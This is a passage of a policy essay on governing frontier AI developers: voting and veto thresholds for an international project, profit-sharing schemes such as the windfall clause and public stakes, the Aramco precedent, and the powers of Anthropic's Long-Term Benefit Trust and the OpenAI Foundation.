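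Similar rules already protect other valuable things. Some cryptocurrency owners require several signatures for each payment. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's system of names, needs at least three of seven appointed people to unlock the master key that protects that system. But no AI chip has a lock that responds to a jointly approved order and withstands tampering by its host. The manufacturer would have to build the holders' public keys into the hardware, and the chip would have to reject old orders that somebody resends. The manufacturer would also have to give up its power to replace the chip's basic software, because anyone with that power could remove the lock. Otherwise Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, could in effect override the veto.

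### How many members should be able to stop a decision

Any rule that makes it easier to block bad decisions also makes it easier to block good ones. Suppose nine members vote on a sound proposal, and each objects one time in ten, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the proposal has a 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, chance of passing. If six votes are enough, the chance rises to 99 percent. With only three members, as at Urenco, 73 percent of sound proposals would pass under unanimity. This helps explain why a small committee can work under a unanimity rule that might keep a larger one from making decisions.

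The same reasoning applies to shutdown switches. Suppose any one of nine governments can shut a site down, and each has a 2 percent chance per year of doing so wrongly, out of malice or because of a false alarm. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent, in a year and about 60 percent over five years.

If more members must act together to block a proposal or order a shutdown, sound proposals pass more often and wrongful shutdowns become rarer, but dangerous proposals are also more likely to pass and real emergencies are more likely to go unanswered. The table is based on each member having a 50% chance of recognising a dangerous proposal or an emergency and acting on it.

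| Members needed to stop something | Sound proposals that pass (%) | Dangers stopped (%) | Wrongful shutdowns per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unanimity, or a single switch) | 39 | 99.8 | 17 |
| 2 | 77 | 98.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 95 | 91.0 | 0.06 |
| 4 (the six-of-nine rule) | 99 | 74.6 | 0.002 |

For shutdowns, requiring two members instead of one offers the best trade-off. It removes more than nine-tenths of the wrongful shutdowns and gives up less than two percentage points of protection. The real improvement is probably larger, because the table treats two misuses in the same year as simultaneous. For approvals, a rule under which three objections block a proposal looks better than MacAskill's, which would let through a quarter of the dangerous plans. However, part of his rule is stricter than the table suggests. The United States would have its own veto, so only about 90 percent of sound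 proposals would pass even with two-thirds of the votes.

These figures don't account for bargaining. A government can object to a proposal it likes in order to get something else, such as a data centre or a trade concession, and it has more leverage if it can veto the proposal alone than if it needs three other governments to help block it. Governments would then object most often to the proposals that the others wanted most.

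The results also change when members act together in blocs. The table compares nine independent members, three blocs of three, and one bloc of nine. Each bloc has the same chance of objecting, or of misusing a switch, as a single member had before.

| Rule | Nine independent members (%) | Three blocs of three (%) | One bloc of nine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals that pass under unanimity | 39 | 73 | 90 |
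| Sound proposals that pass under six of nine | 99 | 97 | 90 |
| Wrongful shutdowns per year, one member needed | 17 | 6 | 2 |
| Wrongful shutdowns per year, two members needed | 1.3 | 6 | 2 |

Blocs make unanimity easier to reach and a single switch less risky, because there are fewer separate opinions. But they remove most of the benefit of requiring two members to act, since an ally can supply the second signature. Under the six-of-nine rule, a bloc of four can veto a proposal alone, which lowers the pass rate from 99 to 90 percent. Blocs also leave fewer chances to notice a danger. With three blocs and a single switch, the members would stop 87.5 percent of dangers instead of 99.8 percent.

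Governments can act as a bloc by accident. Five of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan share intelligence, so one mistaken report could alarm all five at once. A rule requiring two signatures, or even five, would offer little protection against that error.

A treaty could reduce the harm from such errors by making a pause easier to impose than a shutdown. For example, any one member could stop a site for 30 days, but four would have to agree to keep it off for longer. On the figures above, nine independent members would misuse the pause about once every five or six years, and the site would lose about five days a year on average. A hostile member could start another pause as soon as its first one ended, so the treaty would also have to limit how often each member could use the power.

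## Profit shares for people without a vote

Most people affected by frontier AI would have no vote or veto under any of the arrangements described so far. Several proposals would give them a share of the profits instead. These payments look easier to arrange than joint control, since owners may give up money more readily than power. But they are an adequate substitute only if money can meet the claims that people have against a developer.

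### Who has a claim to payment

Communities that host data centres bear local costs. The National links data centres to rising energy costs and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which about 73 percent of American voters opposed building them in their communities. A company that needs local permits can compensate residents by providing cheaper electricity or paying local taxes.

People without a vote can claim payment because they contributed to the technology, lose income from it, or are exposed to danger by it. A profit share suits some of these claims better than others.

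Senator Sanders's US Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, opens with findings that trace AI's economic value to humanity's books, songs, computer code and conversations. On that basis, a profit share would work like an author's royalty. Since nobody can tell how much each text added to a model, an equal payment to everyone is a defensible approximation.

A flat payment is a poor remedy for lost income. A translator in Manila whose clients replaced her with a model would receive the same amount as those clients, who saved money by replacing her.

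Regulators do have a way to put a price on danger. American agencies value preventing one expected death at more than $10 million, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would call for more than $1,000 per person. Sanders's bill aims to pay each American about that much a year. But survivors could not collect much from a company that had just caused a catastrophe, because its shares would be nearly worthless. People would therefore have to be paid for the danger before the harm occurred, but most payments from a share of future profits would come afterwards.

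### The argument for a vote

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asks who should belong to the group that makes a democratic decision. The group cannot settle this by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote. Countries usually include the people who live in their territory. Goodin argues that this makes sense only because neighbours' interests are linked, so what matters is whose interests a decision affects. By that standard, borders are a rough and often inaccurate guide to who should be included.

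The all-affected principle gives a vote to everyone whose interests a decision affects, but nobody knows who these people are until the decision has been made. A person's right to vote would therefore depend on the result of the vote. Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a translation model. If it releases the model, a translator in Manila loses her clients and should have had a vote, but if it does not, she is unaffected and had no claim to one.

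Goodin would give a vote to everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect. Since almost any decision could affect almost anyone, nearly everybody in the world would have a vote on nearly everything. He accepts that the principle implies this, and then considers alternatives for a world that will not adopt it, such as limiting what a state may do to outsiders or making it compensate them.

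Critics think the conclusion suggests that the principle is wrong. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had already argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that being affected by a decision does not by itself entitle someone to a vote on it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice deeply affects all four, but none of them should have a vote. Similarly, a better model from OpenAI could ruin its competitors, but few people think this entitles them to stop its release.

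Equal votes also give the same power to people with different stakes. The translator might lose her living to the new model, which a retired farmer in Norway would hardly notice, yet each would have one vote in about eight billion. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that people's power should be proportional to their stakes. This is fairer, but somebody would have to measure the stakes, and most people would exaggerate their own.

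Nozick's objection seems right for ordinary business decisions but much weaker for catastrophic ones. The rejected suitors have no right to the marriage, but people do have a right not to be killed by someone else's experiment. Narrowed this way, the principle supports the same conclusion as the argument from shared risk, that outsiders should have a say over dangerous training runs but not over prices or products.

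### Whether money can replace the vote

In 1972, the American lawyers Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, someone who wants your house must get your consent and pay whatever price you name. Under a liability rule, they can take it without your consent if they pay a price that a court or an official sets. A vote or veto over AI gives people some of the protection of a property rule, while a compensation scheme gives them the protection of a liability rule.

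Liability rules are common where asking everyone would be impossible. Drivers don't seek the consent of each pedestrian they might hit, and governments can take land for a railway if they pay its owner. Defenders of compensation argue that people have little to complain about if payment leaves them as well off as before. Payment also avoids the work of organizing a vote among eight billion people, and many poor people would probably prefer $100 to a vote that has almost no chance of changing the result.

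But a liability rule needs somebody independent to set the price. The landowner can go to court if the government offers too little, and can vote against the politicians who planned the railway. Under most of the AI schemes, the companies or governments that create the risk also decide the payment. No payment can compensate somebody who dies. People who receive shares also gain when the company grows, so they may be less likely to ask for restrictions that would protect them.

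Money is therefore the better remedy for the translator if she receives enough of it, but it is a weak substitute for the power to refuse a training run that might kill people in every country.

### Who pays, who collects and who can change the terms

| Scheme | Source of the money | Recipients | Votes for recipients | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | A rising percentage of a company's profits above a very high threshold | Humanity in general | None | The company and whoever holds the contract |
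| MacAskill's 10 percent reserve | A tenth of the joint project's equity | Countries in good standing | Probably none | The project's voting members |
| Sanders's bill | Half the stock of large AI companies | People in the United States | Indirect, through a federal commission | Congress |
| Altman's reported idea | 5 percent of the stock of leading American developers | The American public | Not reported | The government and, probably, Congress |
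| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, with possible additions | Whomever the fund selects | None | Anthropic |

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, proposes that a company sign a binding promise, before it becomes extremely rich, to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Under the paper's illustrative schedule, the company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of those between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything higher.

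World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company with a profit of $100 billion would pay nothing. One with a profit of $6 trillion, or 5 percent of world output, would owe about $971 billion:

- 1 percent of the $1.08 trillion in the lower band, or $10.8 billion
- 20 percent of the remaining $4.8 trillion, or $960 billion

Shared equally, the money would come to about $120 for every person alive. The clause's main attraction is that signing costs a company almost nothing today, because the payments are so unlikely. This also means that a company has the strongest reason to escape the promise when the payments come due.

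OpenAI's history shows how such a promise can change. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised everything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps in a reorganisation that gave the non-profit about 26 percent of the company's shares. The non-profit may do well from the exchange, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not oppose it. But the caps were a promise to humanity, and nobody outside the United States took part in replacing them.

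### One country's payout from the 10 percent reserve

MacAskill's plan would divide half of the 10 percent reserve equally among countries in good standing and the other half by population, according to Forethought. The plan lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only, which suggests that the reserve carries no votes.

To estimate a payout, suppose the project distributes $100 billion of profit in a year, about what Alphabet earned in 2024. That is generous for a new AI developer, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year. Suppose also that all 184 UN members outside the nine founding countries are in good standing, and that the founders take nothing from the reserve.

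The reserve then receives $10 billion. Splitting $5 billion equally gives each country $27.2 million. Dividing the other $5 billion among about 7.5 billion people adds 67 cents per person. The Philippines, with about 117 million people, would get $27.2 million plus $78 million.

| Country | Population (millions) | Payout ($ millions) | Per person ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 0.01 | 27 | About 2,700 |
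| Luxembourg | 0.68 | 28 | 41 |
| Philippines | 117 | 105 | 0.90 |
| India | 1,460 | 1,000 | 0.69 |

The equal split gives a citizen of Luxembourg about 60 times as much as a citizen of India. It suits a scheme meant to buy cooperation from governments, since each government makes one decision about whether to cooperate, but it is hard to justify as compensation to people.

The sums are also small. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs about 1.8 million people and earns roughly $40 billion a year. If the government gave these workers the whole $105 million, each would get $58. If AI took only 1 percent of the industry's business, the country would lose nearly four times as much as it received. To pay every Filipino $1,000 a year, the project would have to distribute about $111 trillion, nearly the world's entire annual output.

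The reserve would be worth more if AGI multiplied the size of the world economy, which MacAskill thinks is possible. The draft treaty also offers countries in good standing access to some of the project's models, a commitment not to use AI against their sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. For a small country, these promises may be worth more than the cash.

The Philippines can stay in good standing without giving anything up, because it has no frontier developers to hold below the draft's limit of 10²⁷ operations. China would have to give up its frontier developers in return for about $970 million a year. One Chinese company, Alibaba, pledged in 2025 to spend more than $50 billion on computing and AI over three years. The money alone could not persuade China, so the plan relies on its other incentives, especially the threat to cut countries off from trade in AI.

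The draft does not require a government to pass its payout on to its people. Because the members vote on who is in good standing, a government that objected to the project's plans could lose its payout through a decision it had no part in.

### Public stakes that pay only Americans

Sanders's bill would pay much more, but the money would go only to direct payments and services for the American public, even though the bill's findings say that the wealth AI generates "must benefit humanity". The translator's work is part of the argument for the fund, but she would receive nothing from it.

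The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the Treasury half of every class of stock. It would have to do so again whenever it issued more shares, so that staff options or a later offering could not dilute the public's half.

By taking half of every share class, the government would get around the special shares that protect Anthropic's founders and trust. The company would have to issue a second Class F share and a second Class T share, even if its charter did not allow it. If each pair split its class's votes equally, the government would hold half of the general votes and half of the power to choose the trust's four directors. It could block the founders' or the trust's candidates but not install its own. The bill has no rule for breaking a tie.

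The bill's seven commissioners would publish a record of their votes every quarter and place representatives on the companies' boards. The commissioners' aims would include workers' welfare, public safety and fair competition. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) quotes Sanders's hope that the bill would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives". Of the five schemes, only his clearly attaches votes to the money, though the commission would cast them on the public's behalf.

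The payments are less secure than the votes. In a press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates that distributing 5 percent of the fund would give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. That requires $350 billion in cash a year. But according to Roll Call, the fund could not sell its stock, and Sanders expects the money to come from dividends.

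Private shareholders, who would own the other half of the stock, would have to receive another $350 billion, so the AI companies would need to pay out $700 billion a year. All S&P 500 companies together paid roughly $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies do not yet make a profit. The early payments would probably be far smaller than $1,000, unless the commission used its votes to demand dividends that the companies could not afford.

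Altman's reported proposal is for a stake a tenth as large. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report, he suggested that each leading American developer put 5 percent of its equity into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a dividend. The talks were at an early stage, other developers had not agreed, and Congress might have to approve any deal.

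A 5 percent stake in OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation (Avcioglu 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*), or about $125 per American. If all the companies covered by Sanders's bill gave 5 percent stakes, and his estimate of their value is right, the fund would hold $700 billion. Paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give each American about $100.

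A government stake could also make regulators more lenient. OpenAI wanted to clear political obstacles, according to The Irish Times. The newspaper also reports that President Trump attacked Intel's chief executive but supported the company once the government owned 10 percent of it. One case does not establish that ownership changed his mind. But a government that shares a developer's profits loses money when it delays a model, so profit sharing might weaken the protection that Americans, and indirectly everyone else, get from regulation.

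Other American plans also limit the benefits to Americans. Anthropic has explored a "digital dividend", which Khaleej Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake, FT reports* (2026) describes as payments to Americans funded by taxes on the AI sector. Elon Musk promised one SpaceX share to "every kid in America", a gift that The National values at about $10.7 billion for 73 million children. TAG24 reports that the Treasury secretary wanted to put AI stakes into investment accounts for American children, while the commerce secretary preferred a sovereign wealth fund.

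Politicians choose these recipients because Congress answers to Americans, and a tax that sent American companies' stock to the Philippines would have few supporters.

*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a Verasight survey of 1,690 American adults, in which 69 percent supported forcing AI companies to transfer 50 percent of their stock to a public sovereign wealth fund. The result does not show whether people mainly wanted the income or the control, because the proposal combined compulsion, public ownership and a very large transfer. Stanciuc's reasons for caution include the effect of wording and objections about property rights and investment. A question that mentioned the loss to people's retirement savings might have drawn less support.

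In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, cited by The National, 64 percent of American adults called the speed of AI's development "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". A dividend does not address that concern, since the payments would grow fastest if the companies grew fastest. Neither poll asked people outside the United States, who would get nothing from any of these plans.

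### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Unlike the American plans, it could pay people anywhere. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that it would start with 5 percent of the company's shares. The board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. The company said the fund might give to charities, help workers or pay "specific populations" directly, and ruled out lobbying and political donations.

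Under this rule, the share the fund can hold depends on whether "every 50 percent increase" is measured from the original baseline or from the previous step. Suppose the company is worth three times the baseline. If increases are measured from the baseline, the steps come at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the baseline, so the company has reached four steps and the fund can hold 5 + 4 × 2 = 13 percent. If they are measured from the previous step, the steps come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline, so the company has reached only two and the fund can hold 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 percent.

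| Value compared with the baseline | Fund if steps are equal (%) | Fund if steps compound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7 | 7 |
| 3 times | 13 | 9 |
| 5 times | 21 | 11 |
| 10 times | 41 | 15 |

If the baseline were $1.1 trillion, roughly the company's value at the offering price, the two readings would differ by $132 billion once the company was worth three times as much. The equal-steps reading would need a ceiling, because it would give the fund more than the whole company at 25 times the baseline. Compounding is therefore the more natural reading, but Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* noted in October that Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline, the method or any ceiling. Under either reading, the board could add nothing and leave the fund at 5 percent.

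At the offering price, 5 percent was worth about $55 billion, or roughly $7 per person worldwide. Very little of that is income yet. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion, so 5 percent would be $195 million, or about two cents per person. The fund could raise more by selling shares, but it would then gain less from any later growth.

The larger problem is the fund's lack of independence. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so for now Anthropic has in effect set aside some of its own stock. The public has no claim on the shares until the fund gives them away or spends the proceeds. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf says the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". An American private foundation must distribute at least 5 percent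 of its assets each year. This kind of company has no such duty and discloses less, but it can pay individuals directly, which a charity could not easily do.

The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors gives the fund some protection from investors who would rather keep the money, but the recipients have no such protection from Anthropic. They cannot appoint anyone to the fund or sue if it pays nothing, and they will not know whether they are among the "specific populations" until the company chooses them.

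Anthropic could strengthen the promise by moving the shares to a separate trust with a fixed payout rule and some trustees from outside the United States. Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, suggested in the same report that the fund support existing effective charities. That would distribute money quickly, but the people those charities help would still have no claim on the company.

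### Aramco and the limits of half the profits

Oil-producing countries have a longer history of receiving money without control. In 1933 Saudi Arabia gave Standard Oil of California the right to find and sell its oil in return for a fixed royalty on each ton. By 1950 four American oil companies owned the business, called Aramco. In 1949 Aramco had paid about $43 million in tax to the United States, more than the roughly $39 million it paid Saudi Arabia in total.

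Venezuela had already won half of its oil companies' profits, and the Saudi king's government wanted the same. Aramco agreed in December 1950. Its owners lost little, because American law let them subtract the new Saudi tax from their American one. Between 1950 and 1951, Aramco's payments to Saudi Arabia rose from about $66 million to $110 million, while its American tax fell from about $50 million to $6 million. The American government accepted the loss partly because it wanted a stable ally.

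The American companies still owned every share and ran the business. They also influenced how much profit there was to divide, because profit was calculated from an official "posted" price that oil companies set. If a barrel had a posted price of $1.90 and cost 20 cents to produce, the Saudi half of the profit would be 85 cents. If the companies then cut the posted price by 14 cents, the kingdom would lose 7 cents a barrel without having any say in the decision.

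In August 1960 Standard Oil of New Jersey, one of Aramco's owners, cut its posted prices without the producing countries' consent, and other companies followed. Two Saudis had joined Aramco's board the year before, but they were too few to change its policy. In September Saudi Arabia, Venezuela, Iran, Iraq and Kuwait founded OPEC, at first mainly to defend the price. They wanted control over it because their income depended on it.

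Saudi Arabia then took ownership in stages. It acquired 25 percent of Aramco's operations in 1973 and raised its share to 60 percent in 1974. In 1980 it paid for the rest, with ownership backdated to 1976. The Americans received compensation and continued to buy the oil and help produce it.

Equal profit-sharing without equal control therefore lasted just over twenty years. This was a good result for Aramco's owners, who gave up half their profits but avoided the kind of confrontation that took place in Iran. There, the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company resisted an equal split until early 1951, and the Iranian parliament nationalised its business that spring. Britain organised a boycott of Iranian oil, and in 1953 Britain and the United States helped overthrow the prime minister.

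The Saudi government could improve its terms because the oil lay under its own land. It could pass a law, raise a tax or threaten to take over the wells, and the companies could not move the oil elsewhere. It also sent students abroad and gained experience inside Aramco, so by the 1970s its threat to run the company itself was believable.

In oil, the recipients of profit shares used their income and their territory to demand more. Most people who receive a share of an AI developer's profits without a vote are in a weaker position. The Philippines, for example, has no model weights to seize and no equivalent of an oil well to close. A country that hosts data centres has more power because it can confiscate the chips, but the developer can train its next model elsewhere. With AI, the companies or governments that pay are more likely to be able to offer less. Chip-making countries such as the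 Netherlands are closer to Saudi Arabia's position, but MacAskill's plan already gives them votes.

Even recipients who can vote struggle to protect a payment that politicians control. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's oil dividend roughly in half, and the next year the state supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the amount set by the formula, because legislators must approve the spending each year. According to the findings in Sanders's bill, the payment has since varied from $3,284 a person in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Foreign recipients of an AI dividend would not even be able to vote against the politicians responsible, as Alaskans could.

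Saudi Arabia's experience also shows that money paid by one state to another may not reach the recipient's citizens. The money went to the king's government, and ordinary Saudis had no vote over Aramco or how the government spent its half. MacAskill's reserve would leave the citizens of many countries in the same position.

People without a general vote could still vote on changes to the terms of their profit share. Delaware law already gives holders of non-voting stock a similar right, since a company usually needs the approval of a class of shareholders before it changes that class's rights to its disadvantage. If an independent trust held a separate class of Anthropic shares for people abroad, the founders could not rewrite that class's terms without the trust's approval. But the trust could not make the company pay a dividend or stop it from spending the profits on a larger training run.

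## Oversight councils and trusts

An oversight council is a standing body outside management with a defined power over an organisation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the non-profit foundation that controls OpenAI are examples. People who receive a profit share cannot refuse a dangerous training run, but a council could do so on their behalf if it had enough power and its members were independent of the company.

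### Five powers

A council can have one or more of five powers, which the table applies to a company's plan to release a new model.

| Power | What the council can do about the release |
|---|---|
| Appoint | Choose or remove the directors who oversee the decision |
| Be informed | Learn of the plan and see the test results beforehand |
| Review | Examine the plan and give an opinion on it |
| Delay | Hold the release back for a set time |
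| Forbid | Stop the release for as long as the council objects |

A body can appoint people without having any of the other powers. An American president appoints Supreme Court justices but cannot read their drafts or overturn their rulings. Similarly, a council that elects a company's directors does not gain the right to see the company's secrets.

A council that elects most of a company's board may still be unable to stop the company from releasing a model. If the council has no right to information, its members may learn of the release from the news. They could then replace the directors, but the new directors could not undo any harm the model had already done. Even a council that knew of the plan in advance would have to persuade its directors to act, and the directors might not vote on the release at all, because boards leave many decisions to the chief executive.

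The power to appoint directors is broader than a veto, because directors can eventually change anything the company does, while a veto covers only the decisions on its list. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has the narrower kind of power. It can order Meta to restore a post, but its advice on general policy is not binding and it appoints none of Meta's directors.

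A council's independence also depends on who chooses and removes its members. Members have a reason to avoid offending a company that can dismiss them. Members who choose their own successors are more independent, but nobody outside the council can replace them if they do the job badly.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled when Anthropic's shares began trading. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, joined in July 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris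 Stubbs to the trust*.

Only Shah remains of the five original trustees Anthropic named in 2023. The others included Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation and Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to make AI systems do what people intend. None of the four current trustees has made a career in AI safety, although the company lists it among the trustees' fields. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Bernanke knows how institutions behave in a crisis, and Stubbs can judge technical evidence. But without an AI safety specialist, the trustees depend more on the company's own account of its models.

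Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors for one-year terms, in consultation with the company. The short terms make it easy to replace a weak trustee, but they also let a majority drop a dissenter within a year.

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Advance notice does not give the trust a veto, but it does give it time to act through the directors it elects, who fill four of the board's seven seats. The trustees also advise the board and management on major risks. They cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, so they would have to rely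 on their directors to do it.

Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, looked in Anthropic's prospectus for a rule on who decides whether to release a dangerous model. He told Stokel-Walker (2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*) that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board.

#### Changing the trust

Under the founding rules, the trustees could change the trust by agreement with either Anthropic's board or the other stockholders. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic defended this failsafe by calling the trust an experiment that its designers might not have got right the first time.

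Critics think the failsafe could defeat the trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also points out that the company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. The people the trust is meant to restrain would therefore help enforce it. Outsiders could not check how serious the problem was because, as loops complained in October 2026, Anthropic had not published the agreement.

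Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, thinks the failsafe makes the trust workable. In a paper with Idan Reiter, which Gioino (2026) describes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, he argues that trustees who can lose their powers will avoid extreme decisions. That should reassure investors. But stockholders would be most likely to override the trust when its caution cost them the most money, which is when the public might most need that caution.

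The listing changed who could override the trust. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule it, outside investors matter less than they did when Fried wrote. The staff may be more sympathetic to the mission than Wall Street, but they also own stock, and many would have worked on the model that the trust wanted to stop.

#### What the trust has done

The trust's most visible acts have been its choices of directors, including Jay Kreps, a software executive; Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official. All four are experienced executives, but none is an AI researcher. According to KSL, Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee.

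Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not filled his seat by 7 October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties, so he held the deciding vote for about five months even though the trust was created to control most of the board. The trustees may have had good reasons for the delay, but their right to appoint a director had little effect while the seat was empty.

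In February 2026 Anthropic made its largest change to its safety policy, dropping its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. The board was supposed to consult the trust before changing the policy, but nobody outside the company knows what the trustees advised. They could reasonably have agreed to the change, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue.

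Others saw the change as a betrayal. On the eve of the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. They were criticizing the company rather than the trust, but over the kind of decision that the trust exists to influence. There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or openly opposing management.

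#### The trustees' independence

In response to doubts about the trustees' independence, Anthropic says they own no equity in the company, receive no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. This addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, but trustees could still be influenced by the prospect of a job at the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer.

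Cuéllar may have been an excellent trustee, and nothing suggests that the job influenced his conduct. But a trustee who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it, and outsiders cannot tell which trustees hope to. Regulators often face the same problem, and many governments make officials wait a year or two before joining a company they supervised. Anthropic could easily adopt a similar rule.

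Frazier describes the arrangement as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He says the founders' part in choosing the first trustees might preserve the mission or weaken the trustees' independence. "Gamble" is a fair description of the trust as a whole, because its rules give conscientious trustees considerable influence but provide no remedy if the trustees are timid.

### The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

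In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's commercial business and could dismiss its chief executive, a power that Anthropic's trustees lack. Investors, including Microsoft, had no seats on the board. On 17 November four of the six directors removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving few details.

The dismissal was legally valid, but almost everyone the board depended on opposed it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied its computing and held a licence to its technology. Within three days it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their equity at a company valuation of about $86 billion.

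The board could therefore keep Altman out only by losing nearly everyone who built the models. Microsoft would then have employed them to do similar work, outside the non-profit's control. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

Fried concludes that the directors damaged the cause they were trying to protect, since Altman stayed while several safety-minded directors and researchers left. This assumes that they dismissed him over safety, but according to Stokel-Walker, an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. Whatever the motive, the board's right to dismiss Altman gave it little power once the staff could move together to an employer with money and computers. The directors also made it harder to win over the staff by not explaining themselves.

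Fried's other example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors decided to stop sales through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream. As at OpenAI, the other side could go around the directors.

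Despite these two failures, such bodies can win. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a little over a quarter of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk and holds about three-quarters of the votes. In 2025 it fell out with the company's board over how quickly to replace its members, and seven directors left, including the chair. The foundation got its way without a staff revolt. It wanted faster commercial results, which investors had no reason to resist, and a drug company keeps its patents and factories if staff leave. A council that wanted to slow an AI developer down would have neither advantage.

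### The OpenAI Foundation since 2025

OpenAI's reorganisation turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and its non-profit into the OpenAI Foundation, which received 26 percent of the shares. The foundation controls the company through a separate right to appoint and remove every director.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before they agreed not to oppose the change. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. One of them had to be the chair of the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, who may attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI must also give notice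 of major changes to its governance.

The committee can require changes to OpenAI's safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. If OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judges a new model's risks acceptable, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to release it. An approved release goes ahead unless the committee stops it, so this safeguard works only if the committee notices a problem in time.

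The table compares the two arrangements as they stood in November 2026.

| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of profits | None | 26 percent |
| Directors it appoints | Four of seven | All |
| What it learns | Advance notice of listed actions | What the company's directors learn, through the committee's chair |
| Power over a release | Only through the directors it elects | The committee can halt it |
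| Who chooses its members | The trustees, consulting the company | The foundation's board |
| Who can change the rules | The trustees with the board or stockholders; on Mowshowitz's reading, the founders with employees | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree |

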